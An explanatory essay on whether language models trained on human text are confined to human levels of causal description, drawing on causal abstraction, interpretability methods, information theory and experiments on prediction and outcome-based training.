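# Whether language models are confined to the level of description of their training data, and what interpretability could show

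## What is a level of description, and what would confine a model to one?

Developers build a large language model by training a neural network to predict text. In most of that text, people describe the world to other people using concepts that suit them, such as traffic, fevers, elections, and the temperature of a room. Each of these concepts is a summary. For example, "the room is warm" is true of an enormous number of arrangements of air molecules and doesn't distinguish among them. *Confinement* is the claim that a model trained largely on such summaries cannot represent or reason with causal distinctions finer than those in its training texts.

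A *level of description* is a choice of variables for describing a system. The standard example is a gas. A litre of ideal gas holds around $10^{22}$ particles, and it can be described particle by particle or by its temperature and pressure (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*). Nobody can measure all the particles, and someone reasoning only about temperature and pressure does not need $10^{22}$ variables. A *coarse-graining* is a map that sends many detailed states to one summary state, as the map from particle motions to temperature does. One description has *finer causal grain* than another when its variables separate causes that the other lumps together.

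Statistical physics explains why temperature works as a summary of a gas, but Rubenstein and colleagues note that people often rely on aggregate measurements with little theory to show whether the aggregate is legitimate.

### Three switches, a lamp and a buzzer

In a simple example, a room has three switches, a lamp and a buzzer. The lamp lights whenever at least two switches are on. The buzzer sounds whenever switch 1 is on and is silent otherwise. Each of the eight possible switch settings can be written as three digits, so 110 means that switches 1 and 2 are on and switch 3 is off.

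The eight settings can be coarse-grained into a single variable, "majority on", which is true for 110, 101, 011 and 111 and false for the other four. This variable is enough to determine whether the lamp is lit, so anyone who wants light can use whichever of the four majority settings is easiest. It isn't enough to determine whether the buzzer sounds, because 110 and 011 both have a majority on, but the buzzer sounds in 110 and not in 011.

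The summary still predicts the buzzer fairly well. If someone sets the switches by tossing coins, the buzzer sounds in three of the four settings with a majority and in one of the four without, so a person who knows only whether there is a majority can guess right 75% of the time. But acting on that correlation can fail. If someone turns on switches 2 and 3 to make the buzzer sound and leaves switch 1 off, the lamp lights but the buzzer doesn't sound.

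Medicine had a similar problem with cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues describe trials that assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total blood cholesterol. Some trials found that a higher total reduced heart disease, while others found the reverse. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus Rubenstein and colleagues reported in 2017, LDL makes heart disease worse and HDL protects against it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn more generally against merging variables X, Y and Z into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

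To fix the description so that it covers the buzzer as well as the lamp, it is enough to record the position of switch 1 and how many of the other two switches are on (zero, one or two). This gives six states, where the full description has eight. It leaves out *which* of switches 2 and 3 is on, because nothing in the room depends on that. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) retells an example of Stephen Yablo's that philosophers of causation use to make a related point. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and someone explains a peck by saying that the target was crimson. This explanation is too specific, because it wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target. The right level of detail depends on the effect in question, and a finer description is useful only if some effect depends on the extra detail.

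### When a summary is causally sound

Causal abstraction turns this into an exact test using *interventions*, in which someone sets a variable instead of just observing it. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes two ways to find out what an intervention does to the summary variables. One can intervene on the detailed variables, let the system run and summarise the result, or one can reason with the summary variables alone. The summary is causally consistent with the detailed description if both methods give the same result for every intervention under consideration.

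In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the detailed (low-level) causal model and $\mathcal{H}$ for the summary (high-level) one, the condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the detailed variables, $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the resulting state, $\tau$ is the map that summarises states, and $\omega$ translates a detailed intervention into its summary counterpart. Intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening.

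For the lamp, the high-level rule is "the lamp is lit exactly when a majority is on". When the switches are set to 011, the detailed route uses the wiring, which lights the lamp, and then summarizes the outcome as "majority on, lamp lit". The summary route first reduces the intervention to "make it a majority", and the rule then gives a lit lamp. The two routes agree for this setting and for the other seven. For the buzzer, no rule in terms of the majority passes, because it would have to give a single answer for "majority on", and the wiring gives silence for 011 and noise for 110.

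Geiger and colleagues prove that every summary of this kind breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others, and collapsing the values of what remains. The lamp's summary ignores the buzzer, merges the three switches into one variable with eight values, and collapses those eight values into two. Merging the switches loses no information, but collapsing the values removes switch 1 from the summary.

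Whether a higher-level model is a sound summary depends on which interventions one allows. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33, where members of a group respond the same way to two campaign advertisements. A model with one vote total per group is a sound summary for interventions on the advertisements. It has no obvious counterpart for making voter 3 vote yes, so the example works only if one excludes such interventions. The lamp example has the same restriction. Turning on switch 3 and leaving the others alone may or may not create a majority, depending on how the others are set, so the check above covers only interventions that set all three switches.

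Beckers and Halpern also object that the older, probabilistic definition, due to Rubenstein and colleagues, lets a convenient choice of probabilities hide real differences. The switches show how that can happen. If the occupants always threw all three together, the majority would predict the buzzer perfectly, and no amount of watching would expose the mistake. (How much a body of text can reveal about switch 1 therefore depends on what the text happens to vary.)

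In some systems, the direction of causation between coarse variables depends on which of the underlying variables one can change. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers four variables whose only links are that $X_1$ influences $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ influences $X_2$. The coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Raising the X average by changing $X_1$ also changes the Y average, but raising it by changing $X_2$ does not. Changing $Y_2$ changes the Y average and, through $X_2$, the X average, so the influence then appears to run from Y to X.

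Few real summaries pass the exact test, so researchers also use a graded one, *approximate* abstraction. They choose a distribution over interventions and a measure of agreement, then score the summary by how well the two routes match. The rule "the buzzer sounds exactly when a majority is on" scores 75% because it is right for six of the eight settings. A summary could get a score like that either because it is a little noisy or because it has the wiring wrong.

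### What a language model computes

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. More exactly, it lowers the average, over a very large body of text, of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

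where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula contains no concepts, causes or levels. Whatever representation of the world lowers the number is welcome.

The objective is therefore a poor guide to what training produces. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly grants that "pattern matching" correctly describes the training objective, but compares using it to describe the trained system to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which names the force but leaves out the drainage system. Neither side can win the confinement dispute by pointing at the objective, because "it only predicts text" doesn't specify which internal variables the model uses to make its predictions.

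Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*.

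The residual stream works as a shared communication channel, in a description Kelly repeats. If an early layer computes that switch 1 is on and a late layer uses that information, the stream carries it between them. This makes the stream a natural place to look for such information.

### Reading the activations: features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a single entry in one of these lists of numbers, and networks seldom represent each concept with its own neuron. The same neuron may respond to pictures of cats and pictures of cars, an example that Bereska and Gavves (2024) use in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* to explain *polysemantic* neurons. Researchers instead speak of *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents, often as directions in the space of activations. A direction can involve thousands of neurons, each contributing a little.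 Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors, and they deliberately do not require that humans have a word for it.

The leading hypothesis for why a network would spread its features out is *superposition*. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them that stays small as long as few features are present at once. The activations for the parts of an input then add up to roughly the activations for the whole. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, compared an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of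 both. The sum of the first two came close to the third, whereas adding the raw pixels of two pictures gives only a blurry mixture.

A *probe* is the simplest tool for reading features. Researchers collect activations for many inputs, label each input for some property, such as whether switch 1 is on, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions logistic regression as the basic version. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property in the sense that smoke carries information about fire, a comparison *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes from an older tradition in philosophy.

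Activations can easily carry information about a property, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that processing a sentence cannot add information about its linguistic properties and that, under a mild assumption, BERT and ELMo lose none. Their activations therefore hold exactly as much information about such a property as the sentence itself. If a network is given the words "switch 1 on, switch 2 off, switch 3 off", a strong enough probe will recover the position of switch 1 from the activations, because the input stated it. A probe's success becomes interesting when the probe is simple, or when the text does not explicitly state the property.

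Probes also need someone to name the property first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, which are the same for every input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The $f_i$ are coefficients, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the usual design, penalises large or numerous coefficients. If networks store features in superposition, a sparse code can separate the overlapping directions. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given direction and try to say what it represents.

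People find the results easier to interpret than raw activations. Klindt and colleagues cite an early test on word vectors, from before the current wave of SAEs, in which annotators tried to pick the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with sparse ones. This is evidence about human interpretation, and finding out whether a network computes with the same units takes a different kind of experiment.

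### Changing the activations

Reading a model's activations reveals correlations, but to find out what an internal variable does, researchers change it and watch the output. They can delete a direction or a component (*ablation*), turn a feature up or down (*steering*), or copy activations from one run of the model into another (*activation patching*, which Geiger and colleagues also call an interchange intervention).

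Their worked example is a puzzle whose input is two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, we can first run it on triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. We then run it on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match, and copy into the original run only the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched and answer True. The share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

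The agreement is perfect for a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand to follow the algorithm. A network that learned the task from examples is more informative. Inspecting its weights gave no hint of the algorithm, yet a search over rotations of its hidden activations can find a set of axes along which the algorithm holds. The network encoded the algorithm's variables in directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

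Ablation is a blunter instrument. As Geiger and colleagues observe, it can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

### Three ways to be confined

Confinement is defined by the distinctions that training texts draw, and not all of these are at the level of everyday talk. Training corpora include chemistry papers that discuss single bonds, machine code that specifies which register receives which byte, server logs with a line for every request, and DNA and protein sequences written out letter by letter. A model that reasons about hydrogen bonds has not gone beyond its training texts, because chemists wrote about hydrogen bonds. Logs and sequences are harder to classify because they record fine detail without explaining what causes what. For example, a log of the room might list the states of the switches, lamp and buzzer line after line without mentioning the wiring. It would distinguish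 110 from 011 but draw no causal distinction between them. A model that worked out the role of switch 1 from that log would have gone beyond the text in the relevant sense.

"Confined" can then mean any of three things, and people who argue about it often slide between them.

*The model lacks the information.* Suppose every text about the room reports only whether most of the switches were on, whether the lamp lit, and whether the buzzer sounded. If each switch is set by a coin toss, the best possible prediction is that the buzzer has a three in four chance of sounding when most switches are on and a one in four chance otherwise. If the reports contain no other information about switch 1, a bigger network or longer training will not improve that prediction.

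*The model has the information but forms no variable for it.* Suppose the texts give the positions of all three switches but then mention only the lamp. The position of switch 1 enters the network with the tokens, and a powerful probe could recover it. But predicting the lamp requires only the count, so the network may never form an internal variable that represents switch 1 and that later layers use as such.

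*The model has the variable but does not reason with it.* Suppose the texts also cover the buzzer, and the model tracks switch 1 well enough to complete familiar reports. Someone then asks how to sound the buzzer while keeping the lamp dark. The correct answer is 100 (switch 1 alone), but the model could still reply that it can't be done, because the buzzer and the lamp go on together in most of the texts.

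Without the information, a model can't form a variable for a finer cause, and without the variable, it can't reason with that cause. So one clean demonstration that a model reasons with a finer cause refutes all three claims for that cause, whereas proof that the corpus contained the information refutes only the claim that information is missing. A failure on the buzzer question is weaker evidence of confinement than it looks, because confinement means that a model is unable to do something, and a model can fail at a task it is able to do.

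Philosophers make a similar distinction between carrying information and using it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria for when a language model represents a property. One of them, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates it, is that the system must use the information in its activations to perform the task at hand. The later paper argues that tying representation to a task makes the notion less general and reduces its explanatory power. But the tie is useful for describing confinement, because a model might use switch 1 when it continues a log and ignore it when it writes a plan. Calling such a model simply "confined" or "unconfined" would hide that difference.

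### Two kinds of grain

So far "grain" has referred to how finely a model describes the world. How finely researchers describe the *model* is a separate choice. The usual framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Kelly applies this to language models, where the problem is next-token prediction and the machinery is matrix multiplication on parallel hardware. Both are well understood, but the representations and procedures, which Marr called the algorithmic level, remain obscure.

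More detail about the machinery won't fill the gap by itself. Geiger and colleagues remark that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, because we have every weight, but that these facts explain very little to a human reader. The parts engineers can point to are also awkward units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons and attention heads mix several functions, while whole layers seem too coarse to be the natural units. This is why researchers are interested in features.

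The grain at which we describe a network and the grain at which the network represents the world vary independently. A network with a million neurons might represent nothing about the room except the majority. A neuron-by-neuron account of it would be finely detailed, but the network's representation of the room would still be coarse. Conversely, "this direction stands for switch 1" is a brief description of a network, but it concerns a fine-grained fact about the room. The amount of detail in a model's internals, or in our account of them, is therefore no evidence of whether the model represents finer causes than people write about.

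Coarse-graining the network is easy to confuse with coarse-graining the room, because both use the same mathematics. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the attempt to reverse-engineer language models as a search for approximate causal abstractions, in which a proposed algorithm summarizes the network's detailed causal model. "Majority on" is a summary of the room. An experimenter has to choose both summaries, and a poor choice for the room can go unnoticed. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish taking a network apart and then asking what each part does (reverse engineering) from starting with a concept and looking for the part that matches (concept-based work). Someone who starts with "majority on" and tests it on questions about the lamp may well find it, patch it and see the answers change exactly as predicted. The network could still be tracking switch 1 for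 the buzzer, along a path that none of those questions tested.

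## Does learning from human text impose the human level?

The case for confinement is that a language model learns from text people wrote using their own concepts, so it should end up with those concepts or something poorer. People have reached this conclusion from quite different premises, so a reply that works against one argument may not answer another.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

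Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict strings cannot learn what the strings mean. They define *meaning* as the relation between a piece of language and something outside language, especially what the speaker wants to convey.

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends what B used to send after similar-sounding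 messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave A's message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller also describe a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs, and then asked to run a program. They agree that the test is unfair, and argue that this is because of what the training data leave out.

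This argument is about connecting words to the world, and it applies equally at every level of description. The octopus has no more access to coconuts than to the molecules in them. If the argument works, a model trained on text can't connect words to things at the human level either, so the argument can't show that the model is confined to that level. It does contribute a premise to the case for confinement, which is that a learner cannot recover something that left no trace in its training data.

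That premise is less of a problem for real corpora than for the cable. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a function should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. The developer probably wouldn't need to do this, because the expected output in a unit test is a string of tokens like any other, and a model that infers what the function does will predict those tokens better.

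Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formally studied such clues in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They use the term *assertions* for passages that give indirect evidence about what expressions stand for. They prove that when the same expression can take different values in different contexts, reproducing the language's semantics from assertions can become uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it in general. They conclude that assertions don't provide enough signal to emulate semantics *fully*. But a model is confined only if it can make none of the finer distinctions, and a model that falls well short of full emulation could still tell 110 from 011.

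The prediction about behaviour has also held up poorly. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues that language models draw reasonably good conclusions about described situations in most of the domains people reason about. His example is an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, the sort of physical question the octopus was predicted to fail.

### Models as summaries of what people wrote

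A second group of writers compares language models to markets and bureaucracies. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a market price compresses a huge amount of detail about production into one usable number, and that a large model similarly compresses the text people have accumulated. Such summaries lose information, sometimes with serious consequences. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were growing.

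Text is already a summary of the world before any model is trained on it. Rothschild compares thirty seconds of very low-quality video, at about 2.5 megabytes, with the whole of *War and Peace*, at about 3. Language can be so compact because it encodes the facts people care about and drops the rest. He thinks this is why models trained on language reason so much more generally than models trained on anything else. The world is then compressed twice, first into text and then into the model, and someone defending confinement can argue that the second compression cannot recover what the first dropped.

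Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes how the second compression works. Developers fit a language model to reproduce the distribution of text in its corpus. No corpus contains every possible context, so the model has to smooth. It treats contexts that look different as similar when similar words tend to follow them, and so learns which distinctions it can ignore.

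But whether a model can ignore a distinction depends on whether it changes the words that follow, not on whether the writers drew it. Suppose each entry in a log lists the three switch positions and then what happened. If the entries include only what happened to the lamp, a model can treat 110 and 011 alike without predicting any worse. If they also include the buzzer, treating the two alike makes the predictions worse, even if nobody who kept the log ever wondered what controls the buzzer. A model that reproduced the distribution of this second log perfectly would have to treat 110 and 011 differently.

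Farrell and colleagues don't claim that models are strictly confined to the human level. They suggest that large models might find patterns in text and images that are "invisible to any particular human". Such a pattern could be coarser than anyone's concepts as easily as finer. It might be a trend across a million job applications rather than a hidden cause of one rejection. Their prediction about accuracy is more relevant to fine-grained patterns. They expect models to do best in situations common in the training data and worst in rare or new ones. Many fine causal distinctions matter only in rare situations.

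### What people call a tree

Leo Gao (2023), in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, asks what a predictor would learn from people who look at things and say whether they are trees. These people follow some rule that maps what they see to "tree" or "not a tree", and a good enough fake will fool them. To predict what people will say and do, the predictor should copy the rule along with its mistakes, because people treat a convincing fake as a tree.

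Gao also considers what is *actually* a tree. He tries to define this as the answer people would reach if they kept refining their concept in ways they endorse, for example by studying biology. He notes that the process might never settle, or might take far too long. Even if it settles, its result is less useful for predicting people than the rule they apply today, so training on what people write gives a model no incentive to learn it. He adds that the argument holds for images and video as well as text.

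"Looks like a tree to people" is a coarse-graining that gives a living oak and a convincing plastic oak the same label. If people wrote only these labels, a model would not need to distinguish the two oaks to predict the text.

People write about much more than labels. A plastic oak keeps its leaves in January and has no rings inside, and eventually someone who owns one will mention this. Suppose a model is predicting the diary of a gardener who doesn't know that their new oak is plastic. The gardener admires the tree in October and writes in December that it is still green. The model will predict the January entry better if it has one variable for what the gardener believes and another for what the tree is made of. It needs the belief to predict that the gardener will keep watering the tree, and the material to predict when the gardener will find out.

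So the argument establishes full confinement only for fakes that nobody exposes and that never otherwise affect what people write. Gao wouldn't dispute this, since he expects a system that predicts camera images to learn facts that people don't understand wherever those facts help with the prediction. He mostly worries that people will ask such a system for trees and get things that only look like trees, which could happen even if the system represented the difference well.

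### How much can text reveal about a finer state?

The idea behind all of these arguments, that text cannot give back what the writers' concepts threw away, has an exact form. Let $X$ be the detailed state of some system, $C$ the human concept that summarises it, and $T$ the text. The amount of information that the text carries about the state is their *mutual information*,

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T),$$

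where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, in bits, before anyone reads the text, and $H(X \mid T)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose $X$ influences $T$ only through $C$. This means that once the value of $C$ is fixed, the text doesn't depend any further on the details, so $I(X;T \mid C) = 0$. The information that $C$ and $T$ carry jointly about $X$ can be split up in two ways:

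$$I(X;C) + I(X;T \mid C) = I(X;T) + I(X;C \mid T).$$

The second term on the left is zero and the second term on the right can't be negative, so

$$I(X;T) \le I(X;C).$$

This result is known as the data processing inequality. The same limit applies to anything computed from the text, including the parameters of a model trained on it at any scale.

For the three switches the numbers are easy to work out. If each switch is on or off with equal probability, the position of switch 1 is worth exactly one bit. Now suppose that writers record only whether a majority was on. As with the buzzer, this lets a reader guess right 75% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

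$$h(0.25) = -0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

so an entry carries $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits about switch 1. A second writer who looks at the same setting and also records only the majority adds nothing.

If the writers also mention whether the buzzer sounded, the entry carries the full bit, because the buzzer sounds exactly when switch 1 is on. The writers don't need to know this; they only have to record whether they heard the buzzer. Their concepts are as coarse as before, but the text now has a second source of information about the finer state.

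Several texts together can also determine something that none of their authors knew. For example, if one person records whether switches 1 and 2 match, another records whether 2 and 3 match, and a third records whether most of the three are on, the records together determine the position of every switch.

| What the writers record about one setting | Bits about switch 1 |
|---|---|
| Whether a majority is on | 0.19 |
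| Whether switches 1 and 2 match | 0 |
| Whether switches 2 and 3 match | 0 |
| All three of the above | 1 |
| The majority and the buzzer | 1 |

Neither matching report alone gives any information about switch 1, but together with the majority report they determine the whole setting. If switches 1 and 2 differ, 2 and 3 match, and a majority is on, the setting must be 011. A reader of all three reports knows the position of every switch, even though none of the writers recorded any switch's position. So for a large corpus, the $C$ in the inequality must stand for everything the writers recorded between them, which can be far finer than any one writer's concept.

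Language models can also learn from text that instruments produce. Gao remarks that a lot of internet text consists of log files and other material that people didn't write. People decided what each instrument would measure, and so which columns the log has, but the instrument recorded the values without human judgement. Whether human choice of instruments keeps all such data at a human scale is a separate dispute.

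Having a full bit of information about switch 1 is not the same as knowing how the room works. Suppose the entries record the majority and the buzzer for many random settings, but never any individual switch. A reader will learn only that the two agree 75% of the time. A room where switch 1 has no special role could produce the same frequencies if the majority controlled the buzzer through a faulty contact that reversed the signal a quarter of the time. No number of entries like these will distinguish the two rooms. The reader needs text with the right variation in it, such as a note that someone switched off only switch 1 and the buzzer stopped.

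The inequality is therefore mathematically certain, but it only prevents a model from learning differences that leave no trace in its corpus. Using it to rule out a particular finer distinction requires showing that the distinction affects the text only through the coarser concept. That might be feasible for the exact positions of the air molecules in a room. It would have been hopeless for the difference between two kinds of cholesterol, even before anyone wrote about them separately, because the contradictory results of the diet trials were already a sign that total cholesterol left something out.

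### Predicting a text can take more than writing it

The main argument against confinement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He imagines being in a box and having to predict the next word of everything on the internet, and says the difficulty of this task doesn't stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. The person who made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line.

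Two of his other examples are more relevant to causal grain. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and a news story records what happened on a certain day. The writers often couldn't have predicted these outcomes and didn't need to. A chemist only has to weigh the product to report a yield, but the yield may have depended on a trace of moisture that the chemist never thought about. If the methods section contains a hint of the moisture, such as a humid month or an unsealed flask, a model that uses the hint will predict the yield better than one that has only the chemist's concepts. If the methods section contains no hint, the inequality applies and no model can do better.

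The prime number example is different because factoring a number takes more computation than multiplying its factors, but doesn't give a finer description of the number. A model could factor better than people without separating any causes that people lump together. The essay therefore supports a broader conclusion about models' ability than about how finely they describe things.

A model trained on human text has to predict human mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that predicting which errors a person will make requires knowing things about the person that the person doesn't, so learning from fallible people need not produce a fallible model. The same applies to Gao's tree rule. A model that can predict which fakes will fool people has to represent what gives people the impression of a tree, which few people could write down.

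Sloan (2025), in *Reasons-ing models*, takes a middle position. He thinks that large models infer the reasons people had for writing a text, which are causes of the text that writers often leave unstated. But he thinks that the training data limit the range of reasons a model can learn, and that a model probably can't come up with a truly new reason for writing.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on the difference between producing data and predicting it. They begin with Ilya Sutskever's remark that to predict the murderer's name when the detective in a murder mystery reveals it, a model must have worked out who did it from the evidence. But the mystery's author may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues afterwards.

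One of their experiments uses a *cellular automaton*, a row of on-or-off cells that all update at each step, each according to a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The experimenters ran an automaton called rule 30 for four steps on random rows of 32 cells. They then trained a language model to predict the final row from the starting row with its first $h$ cells removed. Generating this data only requires running the rule forwards, but predicting it well also requires working backwards from the part of the final row already seen to the missing cells. The trained model learned to do this, and its loss fell to $h$ bits, which is exactly the uncertainty in the $h$ missing cells.

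In a second experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of how likely each symbol was to follow the previous one. The model received this table with some probabilities missing. It learned to use the entries it had, and later in training it also learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data contained no procedure for estimating anything.

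These results refute the general principle that a predictor can't acquire anything that wasn't in the process that made its data. They don't show that models trained on ordinary text acquire finer causes. In both experiments the hidden part was small, a simple rule connected it to the output, and the model trained on a large amount of data in which every example turned on it. (Experiments that look inside trained networks for hidden causes come next.)

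### Incentives and what training finds

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay about predictors argued over what it had proved. One agreed that GPTs are trained to predict but denied that this settles whether the resulting systems are predictors, imitators or simulators. Another granted that practically every task, including chess and computing the digits of pi, leaves room above human performance, but defended the essay because many people get this wrong. A third took it to claim only that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. Yudkowsky's examples do establish this, which is enough to defeat the argument that models must stop at our level because we wrote the data. They don't show whether training actually takes models past that level.

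A model can't always learn to work out what its text determines. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't learn to factor products of large primes, although the text determines the answer. Finzi and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. In their first experiment, the computation needed to recover $h$ missing cells grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the model had to try all $2^h$ ways of filling them in and eliminate the ones that didn't fit. There are about a thousand candidates for ten missing cells and about a billion for thirty.

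They also trained models to predict the state of an automaton after 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, using 100 million tokens for each of three rules. In every case the starting row completely determined the answer. With rule 15, whose behaviour is periodic, the models quickly reached optimal predictions. With rule 54 they improved slowly and kept finding more structure. With rule 30 they predicted no better than if the answer had been random, even though training rewarded accurate prediction as strongly as possible.

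The reward can also be too small to matter. In a log that gives the switch positions, a model that tracks only the majority has an average loss of 0.81 bits for each mention of the buzzer, while a model that tracks switch 1 has none. But if only one token in a million reports the buzzer, tracking switch 1 improves the average loss by less than a millionth of a bit per token. Training can make a huge number of other improvements, most of which would reduce the loss more. This is the best mathematical support I can find for Farrell and colleagues' prediction that models will be least accurate where data are rare. It also suggests that a model's finer distinctions will be patchy, with good coverage of whatever people log and measure in bulk.

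Limited computation can lead a model to learn coarser variables even when its data include every detail. One can predict rule 54 many steps ahead exactly by applying the rule repeatedly, but this is slow. A model that is trained on every cell but has to produce the final state directly can't do this. Finzi and colleagues argue that it instead learns approximate shortcuts, such as patterns that travel along the row and regularities in what happens when they collide. These shortcuts won't necessarily match the concepts that people use.

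### Training on outcomes

The model discussed so far learns only by predicting text, but developers now train models in other ways too. For this reason, a reader looking back at Yudkowsky's essay in 2024 called the question about a pure text predictor academic. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* reports the usual response, which is that fine-tuning and human feedback are just extra layers on a machine that basically predicts tokens. Whether a model is confined to the human level of description depends on whether any part of its training lets the world affect it without going through a human concept, and it hardly matters which part counts as basic.

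Human feedback mostly doesn't train a model on the world directly. When people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to get higher ratings, the world affects the ratings only through the raters' impressions. One reader suggested to Gao that a model would have to learn what trees really are if it got live feedback from a person who had asked it to cut one down. Gao replied that the person's judgement would be as easy to fool as before, for instance by replacing the real tree with a papier-mâché one.

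*Reinforcement learning on checked outcomes* is different. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program might run the model's code against a set of tests or verify each step of a proof. In place of the average log-probability of a corpus, the quantity that training increases is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

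where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is an attempt drawn from the model and $r$ is the checker's score. No human text appears in the formula except, usually, in the statement of the problem. The extreme case is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that Finzi and colleagues use as an example. It had no human games to learn from, only the rules and its own play, and it became stronger than any person. But AlphaZero isn't a language model, and it sees the complete state of a board whose rules are fixed, so it shows that human data aren't necessary for learning and leaves the question of hidden causes where it was.

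In the room with the switches, outcome training could have the model propose a setting, which a machine then tries, and reward the model if the buzzer sounds while the lamp stays dark. Only 100 achieves this. A model whose only variable is the majority can keep the lamp dark, but it has to guess among four settings and succeeds a quarter of the time, while a model that represents switch 1 can succeed every time. Because the model can now intervene instead of only reading about what others saw, these trials also settle whether switch 1 controls the buzzer, which the passive records couldn't. Repeated attempts at 100 will sound the buzzer every time if switch 1 controls it, but only a quarter of the time if the majority controls it through a faulty contact.

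A less demanding reward would teach much less. If the model earned it whenever the buzzer sounded, it could answer 111 each time, get the full reward and never learn which switch was responsible. Training also can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Before outcome training, the model's attempts come from what it learned by predicting text, and if all the texts describe the lamp and the buzzer as going on together, 100 may be too improbable for the model to try. The check is also a summary of the world. A pass or fail carries at most one bit per attempt, and if it depends only on the majority, the inequality applies again, with the checker's verdict in place of the human concept.

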